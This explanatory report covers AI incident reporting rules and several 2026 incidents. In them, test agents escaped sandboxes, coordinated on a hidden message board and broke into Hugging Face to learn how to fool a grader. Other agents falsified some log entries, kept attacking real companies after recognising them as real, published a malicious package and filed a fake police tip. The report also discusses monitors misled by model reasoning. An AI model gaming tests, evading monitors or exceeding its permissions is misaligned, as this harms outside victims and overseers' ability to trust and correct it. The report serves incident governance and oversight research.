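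The company would have no duty to tell California about any version of the event, because nobody died or was injured and a false permit application is far from a catastrophe. It might have a duty if the agent had altered its logs to hide the form from the company. That would be deception, but the company would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it could easily decide that it did not.

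European law probably would not require a report either, because the agent caused no serious harm and used a form that was open to everyone. The case would be less clear if the agent had used a real person's name and medical details, because the company would then have to consider whether the agent had seriously breached that person's fundamental rights. If the agent had broken into the agency's database, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might apply.

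Under the federal practices, the original event looks like a control incident. The company had told the agent to work on a practice form, and the agencies list contacting outsiders without permission as an example of such an incident. The company could still argue that a single deleted application was not "significant". It has much discretion over how to interpret that word, and the agencies cannot penalise it for interpreting it in its own favour.

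The task force's demand is the broadest. Hoefer says it covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as uninstructed actions, so the company should probably disclose the form even if an attacker was behind it. Only rules without penalties cover the event.

### What do the rules leave out?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, argues that this weakness affects serious events too. California officials said the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Kara points out that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry.

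SB 53 does not cover the Hugging Face attack, mainly because most of its categories of reportable incidents depend on death, injury or catastrophic harm. An agent can steal data or disrupt a business without physically hurting anyone, and the damage would have to exceed $1 billion to count as catastrophic.

Only the voluntary federal practices now clearly provide for reporting near misses, and Kara recommends that governments require companies to report them. No state or European authority would have had a right to know about the hypothetical company's blocked connection, and the agent would already have done the damage by the time the company had to report anything.

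Kara also wants the rules to include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. SB 53 does not exclude these entirely. Its reporting form has a question about internal use, and large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but these summaries cover expected risks rather than incidents that have happened. European duties apply to companies that deploy a model in the EU, so it is less clear what a company must report about a model it has not yet released. Many of the uninstructed actions that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, when agents often have weaker safeguards than the versions customers use.

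*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks so that governments need not choose between acting too early and waiting too long. It calls on California to ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The high reporting threshold works against this aim because severe harm is rare, so the state may learn very little from incident reports until a disaster has happened. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incident reports it receives. A summary with almost no incidents could mean either that AI is safe or that the law covers very few incidents.

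### Can a reporting duty be too broad?

If the threshold were lower, companies could send more reports than anyone can read. At the rate estimated earlier for the hypothetical company, a developer with 100 million agent runs a quarter would have about 83,000 out-of-scope actions, or more than 900 a day. Most would be trivial, such as an agent opening a file it did not need. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same objection, and England's hospital database shows that the risk is real.

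A large number of reports is harmful only if the recipient cannot sort them. NASA can sort thousands of aviation reports a month because it employs experts to look for the few that matter. The federal government has much less capacity for AI. One of the two bodies that would receive the voluntary reports is the NIST centre that tests AI models. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California must make in implementing SB 53.

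A law could reduce the volume of reports by setting different duties for different events. It could require companies to report quickly whenever an agent affects an outside organisation without permission or defeats a major safeguard, and to report other near misses as quarterly totals, with details of the most informative cases. The hypothetical company would then have to report the building permit form within days, while the blocked connection would appear in a quarterly total. A regulator would have to check those totals against a random sample of logs, because they would omit any events that engineers mistook for bugs.

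The concern about candour is harder to answer. Hoefer points out that a useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to let its lawyers write the report and leave out anything not required, so a broader duty would produce more reports with less information in each.

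Kara proposes pilot schemes for safe harbours. The task force's proposed limit on liability is a rough form of safe harbour, but it covers only cybersecurity incidents and would apply to federal agencies, not to states or private plaintiffs. In the same month that the task force urged federal agencies to show restraint, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

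## What did the incidents of 2026 show about detection and disclosure?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems or sent false information to government websites. Many of the agents were being tested at the time. The companies had to notice what had happened, work out that their own agents were responsible and decide whom to tell. They did some of this within a day and some only after months.

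### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

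Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they reached the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face held material about the benchmark, and on 11 July they broke into its servers. Over the next two days they took credentials, private data and source code.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones, flagged it. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The company did not know whose agents they were, and it reported the attack to the police.

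Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions.

OpenAI learned of the attack from the public notice and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had leaked. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it a day earlier. Neither company yet suspected that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

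At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Agents in a test were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in a campaign separate from the one against Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

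On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records of the intrusion. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

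OpenAI was partly lucky, because the alert that led it to Hugging Face concerned a different attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection, although Hugging Face would probably have asked about the server name eventually.

OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, while California officials said that the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

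### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Its report describes how, from May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service, which gradually became an unauthorised message board. Staff saw parts of this:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team observed an agent using the message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
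- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** The package service had crashed under the agents' traffic. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline.
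- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after rebuilding the service. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed warnings and failed to act on others. The failures to act seem more serious. Automated monitoring worked on 27 June, and responders correctly identified the test responsible. But the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even after the compromise in July.

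The responders treated the July compromise mainly as a software problem. They closed the flaw, removed the shared credential from new work and told the software's maker on 6 July. These repairs were sensible, but OpenAI's report does not describe anyone asking at that stage why its agents kept attacking the service or whether they would look for another flaw, which the agents found within days. The engineer at the hypothetical company made a similar mistake when he logged a blocked connection as a configuration bug, whereas OpenAI's agents had already succeeded.

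These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI's responders may have handled hundreds of harmless alerts in the same weeks, but the report does not include a number. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It plans to define which agent behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a test, which suggests that neither was clear enough in June.

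The report mentions OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee only as reviewers of the investigation and repairs, so outsiders cannot tell when either body first heard about the message board. If the committee learned of it only after 20 July, its power to halt a release could not have helped in June, when the decision was whether to stop a test.

OpenAI claims that the automated monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the monitors read agents' written reasoning, where these agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the claim. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

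### What could the outside investigators examine?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators accepted no payment.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents coordinated hundreds of others, assigned them work and persuaded a few to sacrifice their own tasks for the group's research. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the board at its height quickly took part.

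OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised other systems, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repair plans. The warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of how its staff responded.

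The investigators could not run the internal model that caused most of the damage, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on records the company collected for them, including about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

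They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI was cooperative in other ways. It twice invited the investigators back after an initial two-day visit, gave them more data and let them question nine researchers in some depth. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent, but METR wants broader access in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

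The outside report was valuable partly because it differed from OpenAI's on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that they had gone there for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the test, which fits both accounts.

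The reports also differ on whether agents falsified records of their actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all the cases they noticed were small experiments, and the transcripts may not have been identical to the logs the monitors use. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference. The difference matters because an investigation of an agent usually starts with those records.

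### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests that day, and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

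In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about this, and neither had checked.

The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company whose web address matched a fictional company's name. In four runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but kept going.

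Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the breach. It said it was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

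Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is partly fair, because the company had given the models false information and the internet connection was already open. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

Anthropic's oversight failed earlier in the process than OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff received warnings and let the tests continue, while Anthropic had transcripts of the breaches but had not examined them closely enough to notice. Once it looked, it found the breaches in about two days. An earlier search might have prevented some of the later attacks.

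### Government websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, several involving government websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out tasks on randomly selected sites when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. On 18 July it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. The test instructions forbade the model to create accounts, make purchases or enter personal information, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.

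The police's spam filter caught the fake murder tip before it reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Geo News, *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Anthropic also told the authorities about the 20 visa applications its models had submitted to the State Department, which did not process them because they were incomplete.

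Anthropic wrote that such cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. That seems true of the cases it found, but the false tip had little impact largely because the police filter kept it from reaching a detective. Otherwise, it could have wasted time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

In September OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal. Geo News described the incident as the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's agents had also interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

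### How long did detection and disclosure take?

The table gives the dates of each event and the three steps that followed, with the number of days since the event in brackets. Detection here means that the developer found the event and linked it to its own agents.

| Incident | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
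| OpenAI agents take control of the package service | 26 June | 5 July (9) | 6 July, to the software's maker (10) | By 26 August (at most 61) |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) |
| Claude models breach three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (88–117) | 30 July (91–120) |
| Claude sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September (72) | Week of 5 October (79–83) | 9 October (83) |
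| Claude submits visa applications | Before late September | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October |

Anthropic said only that its earliest breach happened in April, so the delay can't be calculated exactly. The 72-day figure for the police tip uses a detection date from *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. The White House task force said only that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. If that means 21 to 30 September, the delay was between 65 and 74 days, so 72 is plausible.

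OpenAI took 23 days to discover that its agents had attacked an outside company, counting from the alert on 27 June, or about 55 days counting from the team's observations around 26 May. The nine-day figure for the Hugging Face incident therefore understates OpenAI's delay. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access in about two days.

In the Hugging Face attack, the three breaches and the police tip, most of the delay came before detection, and better monitoring could have saved months. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and Anthropic notified the three organisations within three days of identifying the incidents. For the police tip, at least a week passed between detection and notice. The developers made each of these cases public within 15 days of detection, so California's deadline would probably not have made them act faster even if the law had covered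 the events.

OpenAI also had a strong reason to identify itself quickly in July, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told the police. OpenAI was slower to disclose the compromise of its own package service, which no outside victim had made public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, a month after it detected the compromise. The full account of the earlier warnings followed three weeks later.

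### Which layer caught each event?

Ordinary security systems outside the AI companies did much of the detection and containment. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the July attack, and the police's spam filter stopped the false tip. The software registry's automated security system removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, but the package had already run on 15 systems. These defences limited the damage, but Anthropic did not learn from them that its models were responsible.

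If agents carried a clear label identifying their developer, the operator of a website or registry would know whom to contact. A model trying to hide its actions might remove the label, but labels could have helped in cases like the police tip and the visa forms, which did not involve a sophisticated escape.

Inside the companies, automated alerts repeatedly detected OpenAI's agents, but staff had to interpret the alerts. Anthropic found the three breached organisations by reviewing its logs. According to The Insider, an outside research lab, Transluce, detected a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents probably linked to OpenAI.

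The press did not discover any of the main incidents, but journalists added facts that a company had left out. Anthropic's October report did not name the outside organisations because some of them had asked not to be named. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release. According to NDTV Profit, The New York Times had reported the visa applications earlier.

The cyber tests had fewer safeguards than the products customers use. OpenAI and Anthropic switch off filters during these tests to measure everything a model can do. OpenAI later ran its customer-facing review system on some of the attack transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic said its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. If both are right, the companies had removed one layer of protection and relied too heavily on the sandbox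 to replace it.

Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI company sometimes has to operate without a safeguard to test a model, but it can add others during the test. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have found its problem sooner by checking the internet connection beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests.

### How complete are the published totals?

Anthropic's review found six runs that led to the three incidents, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is a minimum because it counts only detected breaches, and a reviewer can miss a breach or mistake it for part of the exercise. It also covers only the cyber tests in the review, so it does not measure how often Claude exceeds its limits when customers use it.

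The review missed the police tip because it covered only cybersecurity tests, and the tip came from a different kind of test. Claude had sent the tip on 18 July, five days before the review began, but Anthropic did not discover it for another two months.

CoinGape reports that Anthropic's count of cyber incidents had risen to four by September. The first search may have missed the fourth incident, or the incident may have been outside the scope of that search or happened after it.

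In a much larger search, OpenAI examined millions of runs from training and testing. It found that attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model. It also found that as early as 13 May, agents had used Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents used such credentials to create a repository and run a small application on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but both involved agents using other people's accounts.

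METR has compiled a wider list. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Adding this figure to Anthropic's would not give a meaningful total, because the categories differ and some incidents may appear in both. METR can also list only the incidents it learns about.

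The companies also revised their public reports as they learned more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that Hugging Face softened its language about the agents' search for answers. He rightly argues that dated corrections are a good sign because readers can see what changed, but such revisions also mean that a total published in the first few days may be too low.

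These figures exclude events that nobody detected. People are more likely to notice agents that generate heavy traffic or attack an alert victim, so the published cases probably overrepresent such failures. The message board crashed a server, for example, and Hugging Face had a good monitoring system. By contrast, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed its breach. Companies also decide which records to search and which findings to publish, so a developer with no reported incidents may have safer agents or may have searched less.

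To check how complete their evidence was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts they had for each sender. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The check could not detect agents that never used the board.

Staged breaches can test live monitors, and they could also test a search of old logs. Outsiders would plant fake records in the logs before the search, and the company would publish the share of them that reviewers found, along with the number of real breaches found. If reviewers found 15 of 20 planted records and six real breaches, for example, the logs would probably contain about eight real breaches.

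## Why is it hard to say what caused an AI failure?

After finding an incident in the logs, an investigator has to establish which system acted and why. People call both tasks attribution, but they require different evidence. For example, a network address can connect an agent to a break-in without showing why the agent did it.

### Which system acted?

Suppose the hypothetical company runs 40 agents that all use one account on a storage service. The service's log shows that the account deleted a folder at 2:14 a.m., but not which agent was using the account. If an agent uses a stolen password, the log identifies the password's owner instead of the agent. Agents also carry no standard label that identifies their developer, so Hugging Face could tell in July that agents had attacked it but not whose they were.

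A security executive writing in TechRadar recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential. He also criticises the federal practices of October 2026 for leaving accounts and access tokens off their list of things to monitor. Login records are useful evidence because the system receiving the request creates them, so an agent cannot easily alter them.

The cause of a failure is harder to find when outside firms are involved. An evaluator may build a test environment, rent computers from a cloud provider and run a developer's model on them. A victim who traces the attack will probably find the cloud provider first. The developer has the agent's reasoning, the evaluator has the network settings, and the victim has the login records. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that no single organisation can see every sign of harm.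 Even a developer may need a long time to be sure what happened. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

By then, some records may no longer exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for nothing to be stored. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. If a similar event in a customer's session had taken as long to discover, the record could already have been deleted.

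Even a complete log may not show whether a person or an agent acted. For example, a browser agent's log may contain only screenshots of one session, which would not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a website's terms in an earlier session. In a policy brief for GovAI, Kara recommends that governments require more reliable ways to identify agents and specify which data developers must preserve.

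### The candidate causes

To explain why an agent acted as it did, Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation investigators use for human error. They sort causes into three categories:

- System factors are part of the agent before it starts a task, such as its training and standing instructions.
- Contextual factors are the task itself and the tools and information the agent encounters.
- Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does.

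In this framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead directly to the incident. The framework uses "cognitive" as a label and does not assume that agents have human-like minds.

Training rewards can teach a model behaviour that nobody wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The company suspected that the cause was a combination of changes, including greater use of user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Even with complete access to the model and its training records, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis.

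Instructions can cause a failure through what they contain or what they omit. In May 2025, a change to its standing instructions led xAI's Grok chatbot to bring up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the instructions omitted which systems Claude was allowed to search.

Scaffolding, the software around a model, passes information between the model, its tools and the user. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding does not show it every error message. Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. One agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. It could not have done this if it had only been allowed to read files.

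Hostile input is another possible cause. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders still cannot tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. A mistake would call for better separation of emails from instructions, while knowing compliance would call for changes to how the model responds to malicious requests.

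Human error is often the easiest cause to find, because someone set the password or left the connection open. But an investigator who stops there will miss the latent conditions that James Reason described, such as having no one to check the setting.

These causes overlap, and Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Official forms also differ in how they ask about causes. The European Commission's form initially asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes for the final report. The form proposed by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asks from the start whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as human error and intentional misuse. The Commission's approach seems safer for a first report, because a company that must choose a category within days may later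 defend its choice.

### Why do the usual methods work less well?

A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers working together, so nobody can remove and test the part that made it ignore a warning, as an engineer could test a valve from a power plant. Researchers can study a model's internal activity, but the results are often inconclusive. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos 5 this way after the model published a malicious software package during a test, and found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

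Repeating the event is also difficult. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions, and the websites an agent visited may have changed. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the internal research model had stopped its attack on a real company. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. A single run, good or bad, is therefore poor evidence of how a model tends to behave.

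Sometimes nobody can run the original model, as with the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Testing its successor would not prove what the original would have done.

Asking the model for an explanation does not solve the problem. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about its attack, and was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Its written reasoning during the attack was also unreliable. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic showed other copies the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

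That reasoning could also mislead Anthropic's safeguards. In a later test, new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Investigators should check an agent's account against other records.

### What did NIST's workshop conclude?

On 14 May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss AI incidents. The agency summarised their views in Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss hidden instructions, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. They also said that incidents are hard to reproduce because a model's outputs vary.

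One technical priority for participants was recording more of what happens inside the AI system, including its reasoning, rather than only the network traffic around it. They also wanted common formats for reports and better ways to preserve evidence. Because vendors often control the records, participants called for contracts that give customers audit rights and require vendors to notify them of incidents and supply evidence. Customers have much less bargaining power if they wait until after an incident to ask for a vendor's logs.

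More detailed logs can help investigators, but they also give thieves more to steal, because prompts and records of tool use can contain medical details, trade secrets or passwords. MeriTalk reports that participants identified this tension. NIST plans to consider changes to its log management guide to cover events in a model's lifecycle and forensic evidence, but has set no deadline.

NIST's plan to treat malfunctions separately from attacks also depends on knowing the cause, but a company may not know whether an incident is an attack or a malfunction until it has investigated. Slides NIST prepared for the workshop counted operational failures as malfunctions, along with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

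### A faulty network setting

Suppose a contractor builds a practice network for the hypothetical company, where an agent must break into a server and copy a file. According to the instructions, the agent has no internet access, but the contractor has left a connection open. The practice server has crashed, so the task is impossible. The agent searches more widely, finds a real firm's server with a similar name, guesses the password and copies customer records. It writes that the server is probably part of the exercise, although the login page shows the real firm's address.

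A network engineer blames a misconfiguration, because the agent could not have reached the firm if the route had been closed. A safety researcher blames a misaligned model, meaning one that does not act as its developers intend, because an aligned agent would have stopped at the login page. Both are right, because correcting either fault would have prevented the harm.

To measure how much each factor mattered, the company can use counterfactual reruns, which repeat the event with one thing changed. It builds a harmless copy of the firm's server, restarts the agent from the moment before it left the practice network, and runs each version 100 times.

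| What the company changes | Runs in which the agent breaks into the copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| Closes the route to the internet | 0 |
| Lists the permitted targets in the instructions | 25 |
| Adds a notice naming the server's real owner | 60 |
| Uses a newer model | 20 |

Closing the route prevents every break-in, so the company should do that first. Listing the permitted targets prevents most of them. The notice only reduces break-ins from 70 to 60, which could be chance with only 100 runs of each version. The agent therefore seems to respond to clear limits but not to evidence that its target is real. The company should also count how often the agent looks for another way out when the route is closed, because a high number would mean the company was relying heavily on the network to contain the agent.

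We cannot divide the blame into separate shares from these results, because the effect of each repair depends on whether the company has already made the other. On its own, closing the route prevents all 70 break-ins and changing the model prevents 50, which adds up to more than the 70 that happened. If the company already uses the newer model, closing the route prevents only 20 break-ins, and if it has already closed the route, changing the model prevents none.

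An investigator can average each repair's effect across the two possible orders. The route then accounts for 45 break-ins (the average of 70 and 20) and the model for 25 (the average of 50 and 0). These add up to 70, but averaging is a convention, and a court could reasonably divide responsibility another way.

Anthropic used similar reruns to study its own incidents, in which the same kind of network fault had exposed different weaknesses in two models. Stronger hints that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

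Reruns are simulations, which limits them in a way that is hard to fix. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these rates imply for real systems.

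### The records that reruns need

The hypothetical company can run these tests only if it has kept the right evidence, and several organisations may hold it.

| Record | What an investigator can do with it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, including saved versions from training | Test the model that acted, and see when a tendency appeared | Developer |
| Inputs, reasoning, actions and blocked attempts | Restart the agent from a chosen point | Developer, or the business running the agent |
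| Standing instructions, scaffolding code and random settings | Change one element and hold the others constant | Developer, or the business running the agent |
| Network settings and a copy of the test environment | Repeat the event with the route open or closed | Evaluator or contractor |
| Log of changes to training data and rewards | Look for a cause in training | Developer |
| Login and access records | Check the agent's log against an independent source | Affected organisation |

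The federal practices of October 2026 cover much of this list. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they call on operators to keep whatever an investigation needs of the model, its saved versions, the environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter. The article, written by a law firm, advises companies to reconcile this with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident. Otherwise automatic deletion could destroy the evidence while lawyers are still deciding whether to keep it.

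### What depends on the answer?

If the open route were the only cause, the contractor could close it and the company could confirm the fix the same day. A fault in the model takes more training and new tests to fix, and it affects every product that uses the model. Closing off the practice network would not protect a customer who has deliberately given the agent internet access.

The answer also affects who pays. The company may try to recover its costs from the contractor, while the victim may argue that both were careless. A harm can have more than one legal cause, so proving that the contractor left the route open would not necessarily clear the developer. The law firm suggests that companies investigate under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. That protects a company in court but could keep other developers from learning what caused the failure.

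Other developers need to know the cause of a failure to judge whether they have the same problem. Anthropic's original three incidents, and a fourth from January 2026 that its first search missed, all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Any other developer that used this partner would need to check the partner's networks immediately. A fault in training is harder to warn others about, because each developer trains its models differently and may not know which part of the training caused the fault.

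Anthropic examined models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series but found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, its tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. The bias appeared in some training runs but did not increase as they went on. More alignment training reduced it, so Anthropic may have a partial remedy even though it cannot fully explain the bias.

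### Do companies prefer the operational explanation?

A company has good reasons to blame an incident on an operational failure. The repair is cheap, a contractor may share the blame, and customers can keep trusting the model. In July, Anthropic defended its operational explanation by writing that its models had "arguably reasonably" believed they were in a simulation.

Anthropic later revised its assessment, concluding that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Publishing this less flattering conclusion counts against the suspicion that the company was simply protecting its product. But the revision also suits Anthropic's policy position, since it cites the difficulty of testing alignment as a reason to slow frontier development.

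Even an honest company will tend to find the operational cause first, because an engineer can check a network setting in minutes, while reruns and a search of the training data take much longer. Anthropic blamed its early mistake partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A first report should therefore describe any cause as provisional, especially if the company has examined only the network.

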